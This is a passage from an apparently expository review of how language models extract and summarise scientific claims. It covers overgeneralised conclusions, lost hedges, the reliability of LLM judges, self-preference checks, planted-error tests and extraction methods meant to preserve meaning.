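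The coding counts both serious and minor changes. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, dropping the doses, the comparison and the time limit, which could affect a prescription. Another abstract concluded that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is", which probably wouldn't affect a prescription.

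Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts, but the models differed widely. The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of each model's summaries of them, contained a generalized conclusion. The accuracy prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means there was no such test.

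| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The counts generally rise within each model family, for example from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3. But with the simple prompt, four of the six newer models had lower counts than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, so the trend depends heavily on ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3.

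The paper also recommends Claude for summarising science, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weak evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model in the study. Its count was twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists as significantly different. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, both above the 0.025 threshold that the paper sets for this analysis.

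For the full articles, the models' summaries were compared with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the expert summaries had contained such a conclusion, for example, this odds ratio would imply about 68% for the models, which is a little over twice as common, not nearly five times. The figure covers only three of the ten models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 summaries.

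Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about 1.9 times as high when the prompt asked for accuracy as with the simple prompt, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect, with odds 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

### How far the result applies to claim extraction

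The study measures grammatical form, which is only partly related to meaning. A summary that kept every detail of the blood pressure trial but used the present tense "lowers" would count as generalized. "The drug lowered systolic pressure" would count as restricted, even though it omits the duration, the participants and the size of the effect. The coding therefore flags harmless changes and misses some important omissions.

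Grawitch objects more broadly, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that the study treats the cautious wording of an abstract as the standard, so it counts every broader statement as an error, even one that most readers would reasonably infer. Researchers generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their own papers, and people often want a summary to explain what a result means. On this view, the study measures how closely models follow the text but doesn't show that they mislead anyone.

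A person who asks for a summary may want some interpretation, but a fact-checker working from extracted claims needs to know what the text asserted. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Uwe Peters observes that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning. That change is hard to notice in a list of claims because the list leaves out the original wording.

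The rates themselves probably don't apply to claim extraction. A summariser has to compress a text, while an extractor usually works through it sentence by sentence and can keep more of the wording. The models tested are also at least a year and a half old, and there seems to be no full replication with newer ones. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, but Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal test on a single article.

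### Certainty in newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on newer models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They measured how certainty changes when a model rewrites a single sentence, which is closer to claim extraction than summarising an article is. They used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which.

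Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, models changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. For radiology sentences the range was 24% to 38%. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the radiology reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

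Larger models also changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Human-written news articles about the same findings changed it in 24%, although their writers were not doing exactly the same task. Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters because many claim extraction systems rewrite a sentence several times, for example to select, decontextualise and split it.

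These rates depend on a subjective judgment, and agreement was low among 129 people who compared some of the same pairs (an alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini's ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical annotator's did, so the overall tendency to raise certainty is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty, when they set the temperature to 0, which conflicts with Peters and Chin-Yee's results. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one coded grammatical form while the other judged certainty. Both results could therefore be correct, but a low temperature clearly doesn't reliably prevent distortion.

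Prompting helped more here than in the earlier study. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 51% to 40%, and the share of news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. The average certainty of a large set of claims could therefore match that of the sources even if about two in five claims had changed certainty.

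### Evidence from claim extraction itself

Few studies directly measure how often claim extractors lose hedges, negation or attribution, and none seems to report a separate rate for each. The closest figure comes from VeriFact's annotation of SAFE's claims, which implies that about 6% had lost a condition. Even studies that try to prevent these losses don't usually count them. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, instruct their extractor to identify attribution, negation, and causal and temporal links before it splits a sentence. But their human evaluation scores the claims on general qualities such as clarity and completeness, so it can't show which of these features survived.

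The other evidence is mainly observations and examples. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) used Claude 3.5 to build a dataset of claims from the summaries of research grants. When prompted only for claims, the model often presented plans as findings. For example, a proposal to investigate whether a material conducts heat could become a claim that it does. Prompting for claims and proposed investigations as two separate lists reduced these errors, probably because the plans then had a list of their own. The paper gives no error rate.

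In an example from Tran and colleagues, the source sentence describes the effects of expressing APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, "in iPSC-derived neurons", which are nerve cells grown from reprogrammed stem cells. All three extracted claims omit that phrase. The first is that "APOE4 expression increases" production of a certain protein, which makes a result from cultured cells look like a general fact about the gene. Tran and colleagues use the example to show the benefits of splitting a sentence, and the verifier marks the claim as supported.

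In the demonstration of SciClaims, a system for checking biomedical claims (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025), one extracted claim is stronger than its source. According to the source text, cancer stem cells "are believed to contribute" to the growth and spread of tumours. The extracted claim, that they "play a key role" in both, drops the hedge and makes the contribution a major one.

### When the instructions remove the qualifier

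Some losses occur because the extractor follows its prompt. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, including documents that conflict. To evaluate the system, a language model splits each answer into claims, which are then checked against the documents with another prompt. The splitting prompt tells the model to preserve dates, quantities, names, negation and "temporal scope", but to exclude hedges, citations, discourse markers (such as "however") and statements that the evidence is insufficient, "unless it itself asserts a factual proposition". It is unclear from the wording whether that exception applies to hedges or only to the statements about evidence.

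Leaving out a hedge that reflects only the chatbot's caution is reasonable. Suppose the documents include a 2026 guideline that recommends 100 mg of a drug, and the answer reads "I think the 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg". The evaluator wants to know whether the dose is right, and "I think" has no bearing on that. Removing such phrases also prevents a chatbot from avoiding scrutiny by hedging everything.

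The same rule changes the claim if the hedge is part of the finding. If a document reports that a higher dose "may cause liver damage" and the answer repeats this accurately, the extracted claim could be "A higher dose causes liver damage", which the document doesn't support. In this evaluation, one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as an error, so an accurate answer could fail because of the extractor. The checking prompt might hide the problem, since it requires a match on name, relation, value, negation and time but doesn't mention certainty. A lenient judge could then accept the claim, but it could equally accept an answer that had itself dropped the "may".

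A rule against hedges would affect almost every scientific text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are close to universal in most of the fields it examined. Hedges may be getting rarer in some fields. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use. Even a perfectly faithful extractor can't restore a hedge that a writing tool has already removed from the source text.

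SciClaims goes further and, in one version of its extraction prompt, instructs the model to "Emphasize generalization and scientific assertion" and requires it to rephrase references to a study as general claims. This suits the system's purpose of checking claims against other published research, since a search for "the present study" would find nothing useful. But the blood pressure result would probably become "The drug lowers systolic pressure", with no sign that it came from one trial.

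The evaluation of SciClaims could easily miss over-generalisation. A language model answered eight questions about each claim, and adding the new instructions and a refinement step raised the share of claims that passed all eight from 47% to 76%. One question asks whether the claim has the "relevant qualifiers", but the model sees only the claim when it answers, so it can't check which qualifiers the source contained. Another asks whether the source supports the claim, and more than 99% of claims passed with or without the new instructions. Only this second question could detect over-generalisation, and a model that takes a general claim to mean that something is sometimes true would answer yes.

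Removing expressions of certainty from claims can be justified. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) bases its quality criteria on the AIDA framework, which requires a scientific claim to be atomic, independent, declarative and absolute. An absolute claim states its core content without indicating how certain it is or how anyone discovered it. Omitting these details makes claims from different papers easier to compare, and it is harmless if the database records the certainty and the source in separate fields. If the database records only the sentence, readers cannot tell whether the original paper said "may" or "does".

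*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, takes a different approach and filters out speculative statements after extraction. If a reviewer writes that an improvement "may come from the extra training data", the filter should remove the comment. Omitting the comment is safer than recording the reviewer's guess as a fact. However, if the extractor has already dropped the "may", the filter will treat the statement as an ordinary factual claim and keep it.

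## How reliable the automatic checks are

Language models graded the claims in most of the comparisons so far, and some of the differences they found are small. On entailment, Claimify leads SAFE by 2.4 percentage points. Metropolitansky and Larson found most such gaps statistically significant, but a significance test doesn't account for mistakes by the grading model.

### What hand checks found

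Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed small random samples of GPT-4o's work themselves:

| What GPT-4o did | Sample | Faulty | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided whether a claim is entailed | 80 claims | 5 | 3 unfaithful claims accepted, 2 faithful claims rejected |
| Listed the elements of a sentence | 80 sentences | 4 | 2 lists incomplete, 1 with an unsupported element, 1 made of sentence fragments |
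| Decided whether the claims capture an element | 806 labels | 25 | 24 missing elements counted as captured, 1 the other way round |
| Wrote $C_{\max}$, the version of a claim with all its context | 80 outputs | 4 | 3 with outside information, 1 with context missing |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes on the 80 claims than the NLI model, but its two wrong rejections were similar to the NLI model's, because both claims combined details from several sentences. One claim was that Spaniards first considered flamenco vulgar and later recognised it as a national symbol. The answer as a whole supports this, but no single sentence in it does.

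Two of the three wrongly accepted claims were those about NASA's rover and the critics at the World's Fair. For the third, the source said that "these technologies", meaning digital tools such as telemedicine, could make healthcare more affordable. The claim credited eight medical technologies, including brain mapping and immunotherapy.

GPT-4o made five mistakes on 80 claims, an accuracy of 94%, but a judge that accepted every claim might have done as well. GPT-4o accepted three unfaithful claims and rejected two faithful ones. Accepting everything would have avoided the two wrong rejections, but it would also have let through any unfaithful claims that GPT-4o correctly rejected. GPT-4o therefore did better only if it correctly rejected more than two claims, and the paper doesn't give that number. At the published rates, 20 claims from each of the four extractors would include about three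 rejections. Since two of the rejections in this sample were wrong, GPT-4o may well have correctly rejected only one claim.

The ten-point gap between Claimify and DnD is probably real. GPT-4o could have produced it by mistake only if it wrongly rejected about one DnD claim in ten or missed errors in about one Claimify claim in ten. The gap between Claimify and SAFE is less certain, because GPT-4o missed errors in almost 4% of the sample and nobody knows whether those misses were spread evenly across the extractors.

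Nearly all the coverage mistakes counted information as covered when it wasn't, so the published recall figures are probably a few points too high. In one case, GPT-4o was checking the statement that a Google policy led to "some of Google's most popular products". It marked this as covered by three claims that the policy had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps, although none of them mentions popularity. In another case, it combined several short claims about gene therapy into a statement that the therapy treats diseases by delivering corrected genes, although none of the claims identified this delivery as the way the therapy works.

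These mistakes probably inflate DnD's recall the most, because it splits text finely and so gives the judge more pieces to combine. They may account for part of its 4.6-point lead over Claimify in recall. VeriScore's recall is too far below the others for such mistakes to explain the gap.

The decontextualisation ranking is the least well supported of the three. Claimify leads by only about two points, and 5% of the $C_{\max}$ outputs were faulty. In one, GPT-4o added that fossil fuel vehicles are "powered by internal combustion engines", so the evidence had to support that detail too. The final step, deciding whether the evidence supports each version, uses a prompt adapted from SAFE, and the paper gives no error rate for the adapted prompt.

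### How a judge's mistakes change the reported rate

Suppose an extractor produces 10,000 claims and 5% of them are unfaithful. The judge catches a fifth of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 0.5% of the faithful ones. It therefore flags 100 of the 500 unfaithful claims and about 48 of the 9,500 faithful ones, or about 1.5% of all claims. The published entailment rate would be 98.5% when the true rate is 95%, and about a third of the flagged claims would be faithful.

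In general, let $u$ be the true share of unfaithful claims, $s$ the share of unfaithful claims that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flags. The reported share $q$ is

$$q=su+f(1-u)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are known, and $s$ is larger than $f$, solving for $u$ corrects the result:

$$u=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives an unfaithful share of $(0.01475-0.005)/(0.2-0.005)$, or 5%. If the judge caught 80% of unfaithful claims instead of 20%, the same reported rate would mean only 1.2% were unfaithful. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the catch rate.

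The correction also needs a precise value for $f$. If the judge flags five of 1,000 faithful claims in a test, the true value of $f$ could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.2%. With a catch rate of 20%, the corrected share of unfaithful claims would be 6.4% if $f$ is 0.2% and 1.5% if $f$ is 1.2%.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, use a simpler formula that assumes the judge is equally likely to be wrong about faithful and unfaithful text. If $p$ is the true share of faithful text and $\epsilon$ is the judge's error rate, the reported share is

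$$r=p+\epsilon(1-2p)$$

In one test on sentences from 100 summaries, the verdicts of five open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, disagreed with hand labels 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This is their error rate, $\epsilon$. The annotator labelled 492 sentences and set aside 66 of them as unclear or fragmentary. If 99% of an extractor's claims were faithful, a judge with a 10% error rate in both directions would rate 89.2% of them faithful, which is almost exactly DnD's published score. Most extraction studies use stronger judges than these models, but the example shows that a judge must be very accurate to score an extractor whose claims are nearly all faithful.

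Comparing two extractors is easier than measuring one if the judge's error rates are the same for both. The reported gap is then the true gap multiplied by $s-f$, so it is smaller, but the better extractor still scores higher. With the rates in the first example, a true gap of five points would be reported as one point.

The ranking can reverse if the extractors make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose 2% of one extractor's claims are unfaithful, mostly because of invented details, and the judge catches 80% of them. Another extractor gets 5% wrong, mostly by dropping qualifiers, and the judge catches 20%. With $f$ at 0.5%, the judge flags 2.1% of the first extractor's claims and 1.5% of the second's, so the worse extractor looks better. *Verify with Caution*, a study of automatic evaluators on 14 datasets, examines both how they estimate a system's error rate and how they rank systems.

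*Verify with Caution* (2025) covers two tasks, detecting errors and ranking systems. A judge can do poorly at the first and well at the second, because if it misses the same share of every system's errors, it still ranks the systems correctly.

### Two judges, different objections

Liu and colleagues had two judges, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, grade the same claims, and they report the agreement as Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

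$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The counts in this table are calculated from kappa and the published entailment rates, which together give a rough number of claims that both judges rejected.

| Claims | Total | Qwen3.5 rejected | GLM-5 rejected | Both rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, biographies | 3,253 | 17 | 25 | 9 | 0.42 |
| VeriScore, biographies | 3,567 | 14 | 31 | 6 | 0.26 |
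| TriQua, biographies | 3,565 | 15 | 31 | 11 | 0.48 |
| RefChecker, LongFact | 5,198 | 371 | 487 | 311 | 0.70 |
| VeriScore, LongFact | 10,686 | 317 | 463 | 251 | 0.63 |
| TriQua, LongFact | 10,032 | 146 | 196 | 94 | 0.54 |

The judges agreed on about 99% of VeriScore's biography claims, yet kappa is only 0.26. Liu and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the labels are the same, as they are for the biographies. Here, though, the low value does reflect a real disagreement about which claims to reject. At least one judge rejected 39 claims, and the judges agreed on only six of those. Someone trying to find and repair the unfaithful claims would therefore get a very different list from each judge.

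The biography scores can't support a ranking, because RefChecker comes last when Qwen3.5 is the judge and first when GLM-5 is. The LongFact ranking is much more credible, because the judges agree on it and neighbouring systems are at least 1.5 points apart.

Agreement on decontextualisation was moderate to good, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.69. The judges also checked whether TriQua had attached its qualifiers properly. Both found misuse in only 1% to 2% of the claims that had qualifiers, but agreement was lower, with kappas of 0.41 for the biographies and 0.42 for LongFact. They also differed on the type of misuse. On LongFact, GLM-5 classified 60% of the misuse as qualifiers that described another qualifier instead of the main statement, compared with 33% for Qwen3.5. The overall rate of misuse is therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown by type.

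### When the same model extracts and judges

GPT-4o both wrote and graded the claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison. Because it ran all four extractors, a bias toward its own writing wouldn't necessarily favour any one of them. A more specific risk is that GPT-4o may add information from its training to a claim, then overlook the addition when grading. For example, it may add "NASA's" to a claim about the Curiosity rover when the source doesn't mention NASA. Extractors that add more context create more opportunities for this error.

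Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models don't share the same knowledge and habits, and most large models share facts such as who operates the Curiosity rover. *FactBench* (2024) lists its use of one model for both splitting and labelling as a limitation, but notes that using several models raises costs and requires deciding how to divide the work between them, which it leaves unresolved.

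GLM-5 gave lower entailment rates than Qwen3.5 in all six of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, and Qwen3.5 had written the claims. This could mean that Qwen3.5 favours its own claims, or just that GLM-5 is stricter. A test could separate the two explanations by having both models extract claims from the same texts and both judge all the results. If $R_{jm}$ is the entailment rate that judge $j$ gives to claims written by model $m$, with Q for Qwen3.5 and G for GLM-5, then

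$$\text{self-preference}=(R_{QQ}-R_{GQ})-(R_{QG}-R_{GG})$$

The first bracket shows how much more lenient Qwen3.5 is than GLM-5 on Qwen3.5's claims, and the second shows the same for GLM-5's claims. If GLM-5 is equally strict with both sets of claims, the brackets cancel out. A positive result means the judges favour their own claims, but it doesn't show which does so more.

Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded against Wikipedia. The claims came from answers written by five models, including Gemini itself. For four of the five, the sample included 200 claims that Gemini had marked correct and 200 that it had marked incorrect. Agreement between the two graders (kappa) was 0.84 for Gemini's answers and 0.84 for GPT-4o's, so Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

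This is reassuring about factual grading, but it doesn't settle the question for claim extraction. The graders judged whether claims were true, not whether they were faithful to the answer, and Gemini extracted all the claims, no matter who wrote the answers. Kappa is also higher on the balanced samples than it would be on ordinary extractor output. Agreement was 92% in those two groups, lower than the 99% that gave a kappa of 0.26 for VeriScore's biographies.

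Grading whole sentences instead of claims gave kappas of only 0.63 to 0.70. A sentence can be partly right, which leaves more room for disagreement.

### The limits of human labels

In *FactLens*, Mitra and colleagues (2025) compared automatic evaluators with human judges on subclaims split from more complex claims. The evaluators score atomicity, sufficiency, fabrication, coverage and redundancy, and Mitra and colleagues report that the scores align with human judgments. They give a separate correlation for each quality, which is useful because a judge that recognises overlong claims may still miss invented ones. But correlation can't reveal a constant bias. If a judge scored every list of claims exactly ten points higher than people did, its scores would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

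People also need a shared rule before they agree with each other. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72 in the final round, and 0.86 for the labels they were confident about. However, consistent labels aren't necessarily right for every purpose. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the guidelines excluded speculation and generic statements, much as Claimify does. This probably gave Claimify an advantage in sentence-level coverage.

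Metropolitansky and Larson consider human judgments of decontextualisation too subjective to apply consistently. But the annotators for *SciClaimHunt* (2025), a dataset of scientific claims, agreed particularly well on decontextualisation and substantially on faithfulness. They were all researchers or doctoral students with a computer science background, so a more varied group might agree less.

Careful reviewers can also make debatable decisions. One of the four faulty element lists came from a sentence about Einstein's "recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". GPT-4o listed the constant speed of light as an element, which Metropolitansky and Larson marked as unsupported because it turned one person's view into a general fact. But "recognition", unlike "belief", implies that the thing recognised is true, and on that reading the sentence does support GPT-4o's element.

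Zhang and colleagues suspected a more systematic problem, which they call averaging bias. A summary counts as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but annotators may pass a summary when most of it is right. To test for this, they had their five models label each sentence 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. They then scored each summary by the minimum of its labels, which follows the strict rule because a single 0 makes the whole summary 0, and by the mean, which gives partial credit. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

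The correlations alone are not conclusive, because an unreliable judge could produce the same pattern. One wrong flag changes the minimum to 0 but moves the mean much less. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the judges' error rates would have to be to produce the pattern, and every estimated rate was below that threshold. They write that the confidence intervals were below it too, but their table shows several that extend above it on two datasets. On HaluEval, one of the two datasets with the clearest pattern, judge error can't explain the result under their assumptions. However, HaluEval's labels seem to record whether a summary was an original or a deliberately altered version, so they reveal little about how annotators read.

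The hand checks are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed 78 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

The analysis was then repeated within single sentences, which is closer to claim extraction. A model used FActScore's prompt to split about 10,000 human-labelled summary sentences into subclaims. All five judges found an unsupported subclaim, though not necessarily the same one, in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other.

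Nine of the 20 such sentences they read contained a real error. One gave the wrong number for a council resolution. Another said a city would provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. A third presented chemical concentrations as generally applicable, although the source gave them for two particular laboratory systems.

Twenty sentences are too few for a precise estimate, but those results suggest that about 5% of the sentences people had passed contained an error, which is larger than many of the gaps between extractors. Researchers who validate a judge against such labels will count it as wrong when it correctly flags a changed number or a lost condition. But judges may also be wrong when they agree, since the reviewer didn't confirm the error that five judges had found in each of the other 11 sentences.

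Averaging bias probably affects short claims less, since they contain fewer details for an annotator to average over. A VeriScore claim with a date, a place and a condition is more prone to this bias than "The trial lasted 12 weeks".

### Planting known errors

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by putting errors into claims on purpose and counting how many the judge finds. The clinical-note experiment by Fox and colleagues worked this way, and its judges noticed added or altered facts far more often than missing ones. For claim extraction, the test starts with claims that at least two people have checked against the source. The researcher then makes one change to each claim. With the blood pressure sentence, the changes could look like this:

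| Planted error | Faithful claim | Changed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The authors reported an average fall of 4 mmHg in the trial | The authors reported an average fall of 14 mmHg in the trial |
| Flipped negation | The drug had no effect in patients over 70 | The drug had an effect in patients over 70 |
| Removed qualifier | The drug had no effect in patients over 70 | The drug had no effect |
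| Removed attribution | The authors reported that the drug lowered systolic pressure | The drug lowered systolic pressure |
| Added detail | The trial lasted 12 weeks | The randomised trial lasted 12 weeks |

Someone has to confirm that each change really makes the claim unfaithful, since a judge that accepts a safe deletion hasn't made a mistake.

The test also needs faithful claims, some unchanged and some reworded with the same meaning, such as "three months" for a source that says "a quarter of a year". Otherwise, a judge that rejected anything reworded would get a perfect score. The judge should see the claims one at a time in random order, with the same instructions and premise as in the real evaluation. A different model, or preferably a person, should write the changes, because a judge may be unusually good or bad at spotting its own errors.

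The result should include a separate catch rate for each type of error. If $w_k$ is the share of an extractor's real errors that are of type $k$, and $s_k$ is the judge's catch rate for that type, the overall catch rate is

$$s=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Suppose a judge catches 95% of changed numbers and 15% of removed qualifiers. It would catch 79% of an extractor's errors if four-fifths were changed numbers and the rest removed qualifiers, but only 31% if those proportions were reversed. A single average from the planted test would be wrong for both extractors, so the shares $w_k$ have to come from a hand-labelled sample of each extractor's real output.

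Planting fifty errors of each type would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the true rate is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and reducing it to five points takes about 250 errors of each type. Measuring the false-flag rate takes even more claims, because wrong flags are rare.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A random change from 4 to 14 mmHg can look odd, whereas an extractor's own mistakes are usually plausible. Planted errors would be more realistic if they imitated the errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed, such as a proposal presented as a decision, or "the ayes have it" turned into unanimous support.

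It also helps to read a random sample of the claims that the judge accepted, because any errors it missed are among them. If a careful reader finds no errors in 300 accepted claims, the error rate among all accepted claims is probably below 1%. Metropolitansky and Larson's check covered fewer than 80 accepted claims, and three of them were unfaithful.

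## Extraction methods designed to preserve meaning

### Filtering out unsupported claims

A judge that measures entailment can also be used to filter claims, by deleting every claim it rejects. Wanner and colleagues recommend this for any extraction method. On their biographies, the filter removed the claims that DecompScore had counted as unsupported, an average of 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography for their own prompt.

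They then recalculated FActScore from the remaining claims for 84 combinations of an extraction method and a model that had written the biographies. The score rose in 80 combinations and fell by at most 0.2% in the other four. The removed claims, which the biographies hadn't made, were therefore usually unsupported by Wikipedia as well. Without the filter, they would have lowered the score of the model that wrote the biography.

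Wanner and colleagues write that filtering gives full coherence "by construction", but that is true only by the judge's own standard. If $u$ is again the true share of unfaithful claims, $s$ the judge's catch rate and $f$ its false-flag rate, the share of unfaithful claims after filtering is

$$u'=\frac{u(1-s)}{u(1-s)+(1-u)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 5% of the claims are unfaithful and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the faithful ones. Removing every flagged claim lowers the unfaithful share to about 1% if the judge catches 80% of the unfaithful claims, but only to 4.1% if it catches 20%. The same judge would score the filtered list at about 100% in both cases, so a different judge or a person has to measure the filter's effect.

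Filtering can't restore anything the extractor left out, and it can make an omission harder to notice. Suppose an extractor turns the blood pressure sentence into an accurate claim about the average fall of 4 mmHg and the distorted claim "The drug had no effect". The filter correctly deletes the distorted claim, but that claim was the only trace of the exception for patients over 70, so the list now contains only the average fall. Sending a rejected claim back for correction is safer than deleting it.

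The filter also needs enough context, or it will delete faithful claims in which the extractor has replaced "it" with a name from another sentence. Filtering adds one judgment per claim, which can take more compute than extraction. Wanner and colleagues used 250 GPU-hours for these judgments and 120 to generate the claims.

### Copying the source's words

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) try to prevent changes of meaning instead of removing them afterwards. Their system, HallDetect, checks whether a generated text, such as a summary, agrees with its source document. A small language model extracts claims from the generated text, and an NLI model compares each claim with passages from the document.

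The extraction prompt tells the model to extract each claim exactly as worded in the summary, even if it seems implausible or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge. This is meant to stop the extractor from correcting mistakes, such as changing "French" to "English" in a summary that calls Charles Babbage French. The extractor also never sees the document, so it could correct the summary only from memory. In the paper's example, a summary says that a mayor opposed a rail extension, but in the document the mayor promotes its benefits. The extractor copies the false sentence unchanged, so the NLI model can then find the contradiction.

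Another advantage of copying is that a simple program can check it. If the claim's words don't appear together in the summary, the extractor has changed something.

But a copied claim is often hard to understand on its own. The prompt requires both "standalone sentences" and the exact wording, but a sentence that begins with "he" doesn't stand alone if it is copied exactly. Oukelmoun and colleagues name unresolved references as the main bottleneck in their system. A pronoun separated from the name it refers to can cause the NLI model to falsely detect a contradiction.

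Copying also limits how finely an extractor can split sentences. If it cuts the blood pressure sentence at "but", the second part begins with "it". A separate claim about the length of the trial needs new words, because "In a 12-week trial" isn't a sentence. So an extractor that may only copy will tend to return whole sentences. In the rail example, all three claims are complete sentences from the summary. One of them combines the council's approval, the cost and the purpose of the plan, so the whole claim would fail if only the cost were wrong.

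Words copied exactly from a sentence can still lose their meaning when they are taken out of it. PredPatt builds claims using only the words of the source sentence, and GPT-3.5 then makes them fluent, but the source sentences supported only 86% of the resulting claims. In one biography, a mention of "civil rights" produced the claim "Rights are civil".

HallDetect also omits claims because it allows at most four per sentence and ten per text, whereas Bouchard and colleagues extracted about 25 from a typical chatbot answer. HallDetect did better than other systems of similar size on three of four benchmarks, but Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare the copying prompt with one that allows rewriting, so the results don't show how much copying helps. Storing the copied words next to a rewritten claim would be a sensible compromise, since a reviewer could then compare the two.

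### Listing the relations before splitting

Distill-Align-Decompose (DAD), the system developed by Magomere and colleagues, allows rewriting but makes the model look for connections first. In a single call, the model selects the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, lists the relations in it, and only then splits it. Apart from the list of relations, the steps resemble Claimify's stages. The prompt names seven kinds of relation:

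- attribution ("X says Y")
- cause, which includes purposes and conditions
- time
- comparison
- expansion, such as an example or an alternative
- negation
- membership of a group

In the blood pressure sentence, the model should find an attribution, a contrast and a negation, which ought to make it less likely to drop "the authors reported". But the list has no entry for hedges, and none that clearly covers a restriction such as "in patients over 70". In the final step, the model must preserve numbers, times, places, comparisons, negations and attributions, but again this list doesn't cover "may" or "most".

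The published examples also show that the model can get the relations wrong. One sentence describes a musician as a protégé of King Tubby who worked with other pioneers of the genre. The model lists an attribution, although the sentence doesn't report anyone's words or opinion.

A more serious mistake involves a sentence saying that the footballer Mauro Icardi plays for the Turkish club Galatasaray on loan from Paris Saint-Germain "and the Argentina national team". The writer almost certainly meant that he plays for both Galatasaray and Argentina. DAD returned the claim that he is on loan from the Argentina national team, and the verifier accepted it. Magomere and colleagues attribute the error to the verifier's lack of background knowledge, since national teams don't lend out players. But the extractor had already misinterpreted an ambiguous sentence, and listing relations didn't prevent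 this.

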